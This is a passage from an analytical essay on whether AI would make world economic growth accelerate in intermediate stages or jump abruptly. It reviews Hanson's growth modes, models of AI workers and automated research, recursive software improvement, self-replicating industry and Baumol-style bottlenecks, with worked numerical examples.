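Hanson's projections have changed accordingly. His announcement of the first version, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 abstract gave "weeks, not years". The December 2000 abstract gave "days", but only claimed that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson expected growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, giving a doubling time of a week to a month. That range roughly fits an industrial doubling time of six years,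 but the article cites 15 years, which would give three weeks to three months with the same factors. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, the economy doubles every month or faster after a change that takes less than five years.

He was less confident about when the next transition would come. One method assumes each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, 7.6 times under farming, and at least 9.2 times under industry by 2000. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996, respectively. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as many as animal brains went through, the transition would come in 2072.

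Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted in 1900. The sum of exponentials, fitted only to data up to that year, predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and it actually rose 37-fold. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the transition to industry around 2060. But it gave nearly the same industrial doubling time as the fit to the full data, 6.4 years, so he concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than those of dates.

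### Would a four-year doubling come first?

Suppose the old economy doubles every 15 years, and a new sector that doubles every two weeks simply adds to it. When the new sector is 1% of the old economy, it has to grow a hundredfold to catch up. That takes 6.6 doublings, or about three months.

Total output completes its first one-year doubling when the new sector is about 91% as large as the old economy, just before the two are equal. A year earlier, the new sector was 26 doublings smaller, less than a seventy-millionth of the old economy, so it had contributed practically nothing to growth before the doubling year began. Output rose by only about 20% (a factor of 2^(4/15)) in the four years before that year, far short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires.

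A gradual transition gives the world more warning. Hanson described one in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. Hanson assumed that growth starts at 6% a year and that the transition is as gradual as the one to industry. In his scenario, growth rises by about half a percentage point in 2041, which is no larger than a normal fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046.

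Output rises by 97% over the four calendar years before 2045, just short of a doubling. But the test allows a one-year doubling to span any twelve months, and the first one starts around the middle of 2044. If growth is steady within each calendar year, output rises by only about 70% in the four years before that, so even this path fails the test.

We can use the CES formula to find how gradual a transition has to be to pass. The growth rate of combined output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. While the new mode's weight is small, it grows each year by a factor of

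e^(a × (g_new − g_old))

where the growth rates are logarithmic. For the two-week sector, the gap between the rates is about 18. If a is 1, the new sector's contribution to growth rises nearly 70-million-fold in a year. If a is 0.094, it rises between five- and sixfold. The table uses the same old economy, which doubles every 15 years.

| How the new sector combines with the old economy | a | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling, for a two-week sector | New sector's doubling time at the line between passing and failing |
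|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it, as farming replaced hunting | 2.4 | 20% | about 10 months |
| Adds to it | 1 | 20% | about 7 months |
| Needs it, as industry needed farming | 0.094 | 40% | about 4 weeks |

A path passes if the new sector takes longer to double than the time in the last column. If the new sector can do without the old economy, it must take at least seven to ten months to double. If it needs the old economy as much as industry needed farming, it can double every four weeks and still pass. Hanson's 2008 range of a week to a month falls on both sides of that four-week limit. If a is negative, the elasticity is below one and the slower mode eventually limits growth, so there is no lasting acceleration.

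In the 2008 article, Hanson gave a reason to expect machines to replace human workers abruptly. Different tasks mostly complement each other, so cheap machine work has usually made the remaining human work more valuable. But he thought machines might reach human level at a great many tasks at almost the same time, especially if the first such machines were detailed computer copies of human brains. A small further improvement would then let them take over most work, a change much more like farming replacing hunting than like the rise of industry.

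Finney doubted that any single technology could change growth so quickly. He cited another essay in which Hanson concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broadly applicable technologies, such as computers, and that one new technology was unlikely to produce very high growth quickly. Finney wondered how Hanson reconciled this with his prediction.

Even machines that could replace every worker would at first depend on the old economy for steel, machinery and electricity. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (Binder, 2026) models this dependence using data on what 71 sectors of the American economy buy from each other. It assumes that robots and AI suddenly replace all human labour, that production methods stay the same and that consumption does not fall. Growth cannot jump to its maximum immediately because the economy makes too little machinery and metal. With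 factories running around the clock, energy output first doubles in 2.4 years, then in 1.4 years and then in 1.1. Binder considers energy the best single guide to the size of the whole economy. If he is right, this economy quadruples in less than four years before it first doubles in a single year, so it easily passes the test even though automation is instantaneous.

These figures leave out the time it takes to build factories. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Better technology could make the later doublings much faster.

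Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) asks how fast growth could be with much better technology. An economy cannot keep doubling faster than its power supply can produce the energy needed to build a second power supply. Binder designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible and has to last only one year, instead of the usual twenty-five. After accounting for transport delays and the factories that make the equipment, he estimated that such a system could double in ten days to a month at best. Hanson's two weeks may therefore be physically possible, but only near the limit. Binder also thought that robots and computer chips, which need longer supply chains, could slow growth more than energy does. If the next transition were as gradual as the last, growth would fail Christiano's test only if it came close to these limits.

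### How strong is the evidence for steps?

Hanson's projection is based on two transitions between economies and one comparison with animal brains. As he acknowledged, the comparison measures brain size rather than output. The growth rate for hunters depends almost entirely on three population figures, for two million BC, 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BC because he considered earlier figures especially conjectural.

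The close agreement between Hanson's three samples could easily be a coincidence. If the hunting economy doubled every 22,400 years, ten times as fast as he estimated, then farming was only about 25 times faster than hunting, and hunting was about 1,500 times faster than the growth of brains. The three projected doubling times would then range from a day and a half to three months, instead of clustering around two weeks.

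Even if the modes are real, there may be no pattern in how they follow one another. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky sees no strong reason to expect regular timing or regular increases in growth, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if there is a pattern.

Hanson also chose the number of modes and the way they combine after looking at the data. When the sum of three modes fitted poorly, he used four, and when the fourth had no obvious meaning, he changed the formula. This is a normal way to explore data, but it makes a close fit less impressive. His best hyperbola had a much larger average error, 10%, and reached infinity in 2004, but it also had fewer adjustable parameters than his own models, which had eight each. Roodman complained in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Hanson, like most others in the field, had no explicit statistical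 model for judging how well a curve fits. Hanson reported that his main errors came from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Such long swings affect many neighbouring estimates, so the 54 points provide less evidence than 54 independent estimates would.

The smooth alternative fits the same data poorly in the nineteenth century and in recent decades. Roodman suggests that a model with several interacting variables might fit better.

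The two theories are hard to tell apart over recent centuries because Hanson's preferred fit is so gradual. The CES formula puts world growth at about 0.5% a year in 1700, 1.1% in 1800, 2.6% in 1900 and 5.1% in 2000, so the rate rises smoothly and roughly doubles every century. Only the transition to farming looks like a sudden step, and the figures for that period are among the least reliable.

Growth since 2000 counts against the preferred fit, which gives a current rate of about 5.9% a year, nearly twice the actual rate. De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods explains part of the gap, because it adds about 0.7 percentage points a year on average. Even with that addition, current growth is below 4%.

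The slowdown also weakens the case for a two-week doubling time. If industry's real doubling time is the present 23 years, industry grows only about 40 times faster than farming did. Hanson's method then gives the next mode a doubling time of about five weeks, eight weeks or seven months. If the new sector simply adds to the old economy, the first two fail the test and the third is almost exactly at the threshold. If the transition is as gradual as the one to industry, all three pass, though the five-week mode only narrowly.

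## Why might AI make the world economy grow much faster?

Hanson's modes describe past changes in growth, but they don't explain what would cause another. Economists and AI researchers have proposed three mechanisms. AI could do the work of people, so the economy could build workers as it now builds machines. AI could also do research, which would speed up technological progress. And robots and factories could make more robots and factories with little human help. Each mechanism could raise growth gradually, or have almost no effect until AI became good or cheap enough and then raise it abruptly. An abrupt rise could make the economy skip the intermediate stages.

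### When workers can be built

A common model of the economy is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, L is the number of workers and A is total factor productivity. The exponent on capital, a, is about 0.3 in rich countries. If firms double their capital while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. Each new machine has fewer workers to operate it, so it adds less output than the one before. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth high. In the long run, growth depends on better technology and more workers.

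If AI could do any job, firms could build workers too. Suppose they keep the same balance between equipment and AI workers as they expand. Both K and L then grow in proportion to the total stock of machines, M. Because the exponents a and 1−a add up to one, output does as well:

Y = A × M

Here A has absorbed a constant, so it now measures a year's output per unit of machinery. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows by sAM − δM. Dividing by M gives

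growth rate = s × A − δ

With savings of 25% and depreciation of 5%, the economy grows by 5% a year if A is 0.4, by 15% if A is 0.8 and by 35% if A is 1.6. A single improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in the old economy it raised output once. Steady technological progress thus makes growth accelerate, though the acceleration can be slow. If A improves by 2% a year, growth takes 35 years to rise from 15% to 35%.

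Hanson applied a standard growth model to machine intelligence in 2001. As Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) recount in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, AI in his model first does only the jobs where it has the greatest advantage over people, and eventually does most jobs. Annual growth rises from 4.3% to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40%. The economy would therefore reach an intermediate stage where output doubles about every two years, and growth would not accelerate further.

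Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to become explosive. They used American figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, and assumed that technology stops improving. Growth then settles at 30% a year or more if an AI that can replace an average worker costs no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate the actual cost, they combined the price of computer hardware with a guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. This gave about $15,000 per worker, at which a savings rate of 20% is enough for explosive growth. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved far more. The brain estimate is very uncertain, but the formula also shows what happens at other costs. With depreciation ignored, as in their calculation, and savings of 20%, long-run growth would be:

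| Cost of one AI worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $75,000 | 10% |
| $30,000 | 19% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $3,000 | 93% |

If the cost fell steadily through this range, growth would rise through all the intermediate rates. This growth would pass Christiano's test as long as the cost fell by a factor of less than about 2.5 each year. That limit comes from the same arithmetic that gave a limit of 1.93 for the growth rate itself.

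The result is very different if AI that can do most jobs arrives suddenly and is already cheap. American output was about $27 trillion in 2023. A fifth of that would buy 360 million AI workers at $15,000 each, more than tripling the workforce in a year. In the model, output would be 2.2 times as high by the year's end. An economy that had been growing by 3% would go almost straight to a one-year doubling and fail the test. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such a surge as a separate argument for explosive growth, because quickly automating much of the economy could raise output enormously even if growth later slowed.

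No chip industry could fill an order that large in a year. The delay would spread out the surge, much as shortages of machinery and metal do in Binder's model. Still, the calculation shows that the accumulation of machines does not alone determine whether there are intermediate stages. It matters more whether AI can do most jobs while it is still expensive.

### When AI does the research

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It can be written as

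growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

R is research effort and c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If φ is above 0, percentage growth keeps slowing when the number of researchers is fixed, so steady growth needs ever more research effort. Economists call models of this kind semi-endogenous.

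The ratio λ/φ, called the return to research, is the long-run percentage growth of technology for each 1% growth in research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for the American economy from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort has to rise almost ninefold every time productivity doubles, just to keep productivity growth constant.

AI could speed up economic growth by adding to the world's research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that this effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more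 than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

AI's contribution to research could stay small for a long time and then dominate within a year or two. Suppose AI research labour starts at 1% of human research labour and grows tenfold each year. If human labour stays at 100, total effort is 101 in the first year, then 110, 200 and 1,100. If the pace of technological progress is proportional to total effort (λ = 1), technology improves at nearly its old pace for two years and at eleven times that pace in the fourth. With λ at 0.5, the pace in the fourth year is a little over three times the old one.

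Even a century of progress in a decade would not necessarily make the economy skip the intermediate stages. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, it would instead grow by about 10% a year. Capital accumulates as productivity rises, so in the standard model output per worker eventually grows by about 15% a year and doubles roughly every five years. If AI sped up research while people still did the rest of the work, the world economy would therefore be near the middle of Christiano's range.

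### When research feeds back on itself

Growth can go much higher if the results of research increase research effort. One way is through the whole economy, when extra output pays for more AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this makes growth hyperbolic if

λ/φ + b > 1

The exponent b measures how strongly output responds to the stock of machines, including AI workers. If doubling all the machines doubles output, b is 1. With a return to research of 0.32, growth would accelerate for any b above 0.68, so it could accelerate even if scarce land or energy kept output from doubling along with the machines.

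This loop accelerates growth gently. When b is 1, the economy's growth rate is roughly proportional to A, so it can rise only as fast as technology improves. Solving the equations together shows that technology contributes a fraction λ/(1 + φ) of the growth in output. This fraction is the exponent B in the hyperbolic equation used for the historical record. If λ is 1, φ is about 3.1 and B is 0.24, so each doubling of output takes about 15% less time than the last. Lower values of λ make B lower. A smooth hyperbola fails Christiano's test only if B is above 2, so an economy driven by this loop passes easily once the loop is running, and could fail only if the loop started too abruptly.

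In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the conditions under which automating research could make growth accelerate without limit. They also noted that essential tasks AI cannot do might hold growth back. Tom Davidson reviewed growth models in 2021 and put the probability of explosive growth this century at about 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. He argued that AI would restore the link between output and research effort that falling fertility had broken.

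The loop is potentially much faster in AI software, where a discovery can increase research effort without anyone building anything. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard model. Research effort equals computing power times software efficiency, so with a fixed stock of computers R is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

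growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−φ)

Software progress accelerates if λ is greater than φ, meaning the return to research is above 1. Suppose efficiency takes six months to double the first time. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.4, the next three doublings take about 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after just under four years. Swapping the two values lengthens those doublings to 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months, so progress gradually slows.

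The outcome depends on whether the return is above or below 1, and researchers disagree about that. They usually estimate it by comparing past growth in the quality of algorithms with past growth in the research inputs that produced it, a method described in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the return above 1. They think the first systems able to fully automate AI development could lead to dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power.

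Epoch AI objects that research can be divided only so far. A million AI researchers working for one day may achieve less than a thousand working for three years, though the total effort is about the same, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Historical growth rates come from teams that expanded over years, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when effort rises a hundredfold in weeks.

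### Several loops together

Research in one field can also speed up research in another. Suppose that improving software by 1% increases the yearly improvement in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%, while improving chips by 1% increases the yearly improvement in chips by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Neither field can sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so their percentage growth rates increase. With more fields, growth can accelerate in this way if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is greater than 1.

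*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general model in which research sectors improve one another's technology and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors was enough for output to reach a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change this, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

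Six years leaves little time for intermediate stages. A single smooth hyperbola that starts at 3% growth and reaches infinity in six years would need a B of about 5.6, far above the limit of 2. But a model with several interacting sectors need not follow such a curve. If automation immediately raised growth to 20%, output would double in the first four years and the economy could still pass.

The loops also differ in speed. Better software can be in use within weeks, while a new chip design takes longer and a new chip factory longer still. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If these estimates are right, the loop most likely to keep accelerating is also the slowest, which would tend to spread the acceleration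 over a longer period.

### Are the loops strong enough now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as a state in which AI alone speeds up AI progress, without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. This could start while people were still doing some of the research. It might also never start, even if research were fully automated, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

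They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Three quantities determine whether the loop is strong enough:

- The return to research. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, which gives a return of about 1.
- The effect of more efficient algorithms on capabilities. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
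- The effect of better AI on research effort. They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

With a return of 1, research effort must double whenever efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

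The actual figure seems to be lower. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Since then, the index has risen by 16 points, and Anthropic engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and faster human work does not raise research effort by the same amount, because research also needs computing power for experiments. They concluded that the loops are not yet strong enough but are getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

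The margin depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole process of building AI improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7% per point, which is below the 9% figure. But if Claude has only doubled engineers' productivity, the gain is 4.4% per point, which is below either threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower the return. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The current estimates therefore can't settle whether the gain exceeds the threshold.

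Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. In one example, a system needs two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much computing power as before. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. And some algorithms may only be useful with much more computing power than anyone has built.

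Even a sustained acceleration in software might improve only narrow capabilities. AI could become very good at writing code and optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improve far less at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Algorithms would then advance very quickly while world economic growth barely changed. If a later discovery made the same systems broadly useful, much of the effect on output could arrive at once, causing growth to skip stages.

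Firms may also use AI for less ambitious research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI makes radical innovations easier but also helps competitors replace them sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms turn to smaller, safer improvements. More frequent innovations can make up for their smaller size, but in some simulations the growth of knowledge slows.

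Ord raises a more basic doubt about models that reach infinity. Each cycle of improvement takes time, because the next system has to be designed, trained and tested. Suppose each generation takes three months and the improvements are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and so on. Capabilities then grow faster than any exponential, but they are finite at every date. A singularity requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero. Ord also shows that even in a smooth model, growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity, for instance if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability. Economists usually miss this case because their equations use powers.

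The length of a software generation matters more for Christiano's test than whether the curve ends in infinity. If software takes years to improve enough to transform the economy, output has time to respond to each generation, but if ten generations pass in a year, output may not respond until the last.

### When factories build factories

Research needs to affect physical production before most of the economy can grow quickly. The simplest model of an industry that reproduces itself has the same form as the model of machine workers:

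growth rate = s × p − δ

Here p is the amount of new equipment that a unit of existing equipment can make in a year, including the robots, power stations and mines it depends on. Suppose p is 1.6, half of the equipment's capacity goes into making more equipment, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year.

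Unlike research, building more factories does not require new ideas, because a second factory can use the same design as the first. That is one reason to agree with Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, who argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. But an industry that copied itself at a constant rate would grow exponentially, and its growth rate would rise only as better technology raised p.

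Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace them, and factories run without people. Finally, very small machines assemble materials with atomic precision.

In the first stage, AI could raise output without robots by telling workers with little training how to repair a turbine or wire a building. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that such guidance could make manual workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, while people who had lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. The three factors are guesses, and the gains might overlap, since someone who already works twice as well may gain less from a better-run firm.

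Whether this stage would be an intermediate one depends on what "a few years" means. A tenfold rise spread evenly over four years is growth of 78% a year. Output would not double in any single year but would more than triple in two, so the stage would count as intermediate if faster growth followed. Spread evenly over three years, the same rise is growth of 115% a year. The first one-year doubling would then begin straight after an ordinary period of 3% growth, and the stage would not count as intermediate. But physical goods are only part of world output, and firms would adopt the new methods at different times, which both make that outcome less likely.

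In the second stage, the speed of growth depends on how quickly robots and the equipment around them can double in number. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology and AI that does all the thinking. Binder's estimate, which he discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, is similar, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

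An industry that doubles every year should not make the world economy skip the intermediate stages of growth. A new sector that simply adds to the old economy would have to double in less than about seven months to do that. If robots produced 1% of world output and doubled their output every year, they would need nearly seven years to match the rest of the economy, and total growth would rise gradually over that time.

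Robot production is still small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Production of all types of robots was doubling about every three years. The supply of high-precision gears limits humanoid production to around 500,000 a year, which would take five more six-month doublings, or two and a half years, to reach. Epoch expects suppliers to raise this limit as demand grows. But even 500,000 new robots a year would be few compared with the 165 million workers in the United States alone.

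Growth could be fastest in the third stage. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. That is faster than Binder's solar limit, a doubling time of ten days to a month, so it would need a better energy source or much lighter equipment. Weekly doubling would fail Christiano's test only if the economy reached such technology before the slower stages had changed it much. If AI-directed workers and ordinary robots came first, output would already have doubled several times.

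### The case against explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed their three arguments for explosive growth (increasing returns, a fast-growing AI workforce and a surge from sudden automation) against nine objections, including the following:

- Governments could restrict the development or use of AI.
- Land, energy and other inputs that cannot be increased quickly could limit production.
- People might prefer goods and services that other people provide.
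- Developers might fail to make AI systems do what their users want.
- Automation might proceed too slowly.
- Physical limits might stop growth soon after automation.

They found none of these objections decisive, and many lack numbers. Land is scarce, for example, but this does not show whether land would stop growth at 5% or at 500%. They took regulation more seriously, but to prevent explosive growth it would probably have to last for a long time and cover the whole world, while the cost of training AI kept falling and the rewards for defecting grew. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

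The models are also being applied far outside the conditions economists have observed. Their exponents come from economies whose workforces could not triple in a year, and nobody has measured what happens when that is possible. Institutions such as property rights and courts may explain more of past growth than research does, in which case adding AI workers and researchers would achieve less. The models give good reason to expect growth to accelerate if AI could replace nearly all human labour, but they are a much weaker guide to how fast the economy would grow.

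Most of the objections make intermediate stages more likely if they are only partly right. An energy shortage that doesn't prevent growth of 100% a year can still delay it, and slow adoption spreads the same gains over more years. Regulation is different because a government can remove it suddenly. If bans held back AI workers while their cost fell from $150,000 to $3,000, and every major country then lifted its ban at once, the economy would have missed the years when growth could have risen gradually.

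## How far would work that AI cannot do hold growth back?

The models that produce explosive growth assume that AI can do nearly every job. If AI could do only most jobs, the remaining ones might hold back the whole economy. This is the main reason many economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, even if it improves quickly.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care from other people. Machines raise the output of goods by 20% a year, the amount of care stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Total output grows by 9% in the first year. But the price of goods falls so fast that people spend a smaller share of their money on them, even though they buy more. After ten years, goods make up only 14% of spending, and total output grows by 2.4% the next year. Total output never reaches twice its starting level, however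 many goods the machines produce.

Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it in the 1960s to explain the rising cost of services such as live music. If the elasticity is below one, activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. If it were above one, people would spend a growing share of their money on the cheap goods instead, and growth would rise towards 20%.

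Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They showed that growth can stay steady, with capital's share of income well below 100%, even when machines do almost everything.

Computers have followed Baumol's pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing power, but its price has fallen so much that they spend a smaller share of their income on it.

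### When machines work for free

A simple example shows how fast automation has to be for growth to become explosive. Assume that machines do the automated tasks at no cost, and that the workers who used to do them spread evenly over the remaining tasks. Then

output = constant × 1 / (unautomated share)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so automating half of all tasks raises output fourfold. Output doubles once because the free tasks no longer limit production, and again because each remaining task has twice as many workers.

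The growth rate depends on how quickly the unautomated share shrinks.

| Output doubles in | Yearly fall in unautomated share, σ = 0.5 | Yearly fall in unautomated share, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 8 years | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| 4 years | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| 2 years | 15.9% | 21.5% |
| 1 year | 29.3% | 38.4% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by people in American business has fallen by about 1.7% a year since 1950. With σ at 0.5, automation would have to be about twenty times as fast for output to double in one year.

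These are percentages of the tasks that remain, so a constant number of newly automated tasks has a growing effect. Suppose machines take over 4% of today's human tasks every year, which would complete the process in 25 years. With σ at 0.5, growth would accelerate as follows:

| Year | Tasks still done by people | Output (start = 1) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 8.5% |
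| 10 | 60% | 2.8 | 15% |
| 13 | 48% | 4.3 | 19% |
| 19 | 24% | 17 | 44% |
| 21 | 16% | 39 | 78% |
| 22 | 12% | 69 | 125% |

Output rises almost fivefold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the path easily passes Christiano's test. The path is an exact hyperbola with B equal to 1 − σ, which is 0.5 here and close to Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55. A hyperbola fails the test only if B is above 2, and B cannot be above 1 here because σ cannot be negative. Steady automation therefore makes growth accelerate in stages for any σ below one. With σ at 0.5, the path passes as long as automating everything takes about five years or more.

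Bottlenecks can hold growth down for decades without making it accelerate in stages, if AI then takes over the last tasks quickly. Suppose AI takes over 40% of tasks in twenty years, which gives growth of about 5% a year. Better AI and robots then take over nine-tenths of the remaining tasks in a single year. The formula gives a hundredfold rise in output that year, after growth of only about 23% over the previous four years.

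The economy could not grow a hundredfold in a year, because machines cost money and take time to build. The assumption that machines are free matters most near the end, when few workers remain and output depends mainly on the number of machines.

### The projections of Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti's model adds the cost of machines and a reason for automation to speed up. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch when the machine becomes cheaper. Part of output funds research, which improves machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so funds more research. The model's return to research is one-third, almost the same as the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use.

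They set σ at 0.3. In a survey of many studies, the average elasticity between capital and labour was about 0.3, while newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are upper limits for σ, because they also include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise.

With an elasticity this low, even free AI would add little if it could do only some tasks. The table shows the one-time gain in output if AI did all the work of today's software (about 2% of the economy) or all cognitive work (a third, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate).

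| Elasticity between tasks | Free software | Free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These calculations keep the output of all other tasks fixed. If displaced programmers and accountants moved into other work, the gains would be larger.

The estimate of past automation has a weaker basis. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks that American business has needed over the past century and to judge how much of each task machines did in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti then calculated that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation was actually half as fast, that figure falls to 0.1 points.

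They ran the model with two sets of numbers. In one, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. The growth rates below are for income per head, so they exclude population growth of 1% a year.

| | Past trend continues | Whole economy like computers |
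|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | close to 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Later result | 2.5% growth in 2075 | infinite income just before 2060 |

If the past trend continues, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the faster case, income becomes infinite if machines can eventually do every task. But if people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

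The faster path would be a slow takeoff, with total output growing by about 10% a year in 2040, roughly two decades before the explosion. On a smooth hyperbola this corresponds to a B of about 0.5, so several slower doublings would come before the first one-year doubling. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which the American economy has not had, so a change that began today would reach each stage several years later.

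In the slower case, if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, income growth eventually rises to 19% a year. With population growth, output would then double in just under four years, but it would never double within a single year. The economy would settle permanently in one of the intermediate stages, but only long after 2100.

The difference between this outcome and an explosion is small. The model explodes if a measure of its feedback is above one. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for this measure:

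(0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%

It is 0.98 with an automation rate of 1.7% and σ at 0.3. If σ is 0.5, which is within the range of recent estimates, it rises to 1.3, and growth explodes even though automation is no faster than in the past. A full calculation would also refit the other parameters. The estimates therefore do not show whether growth would explode in the very long run. They better support the claim that past rates of automation would not transform growth within a few decades.

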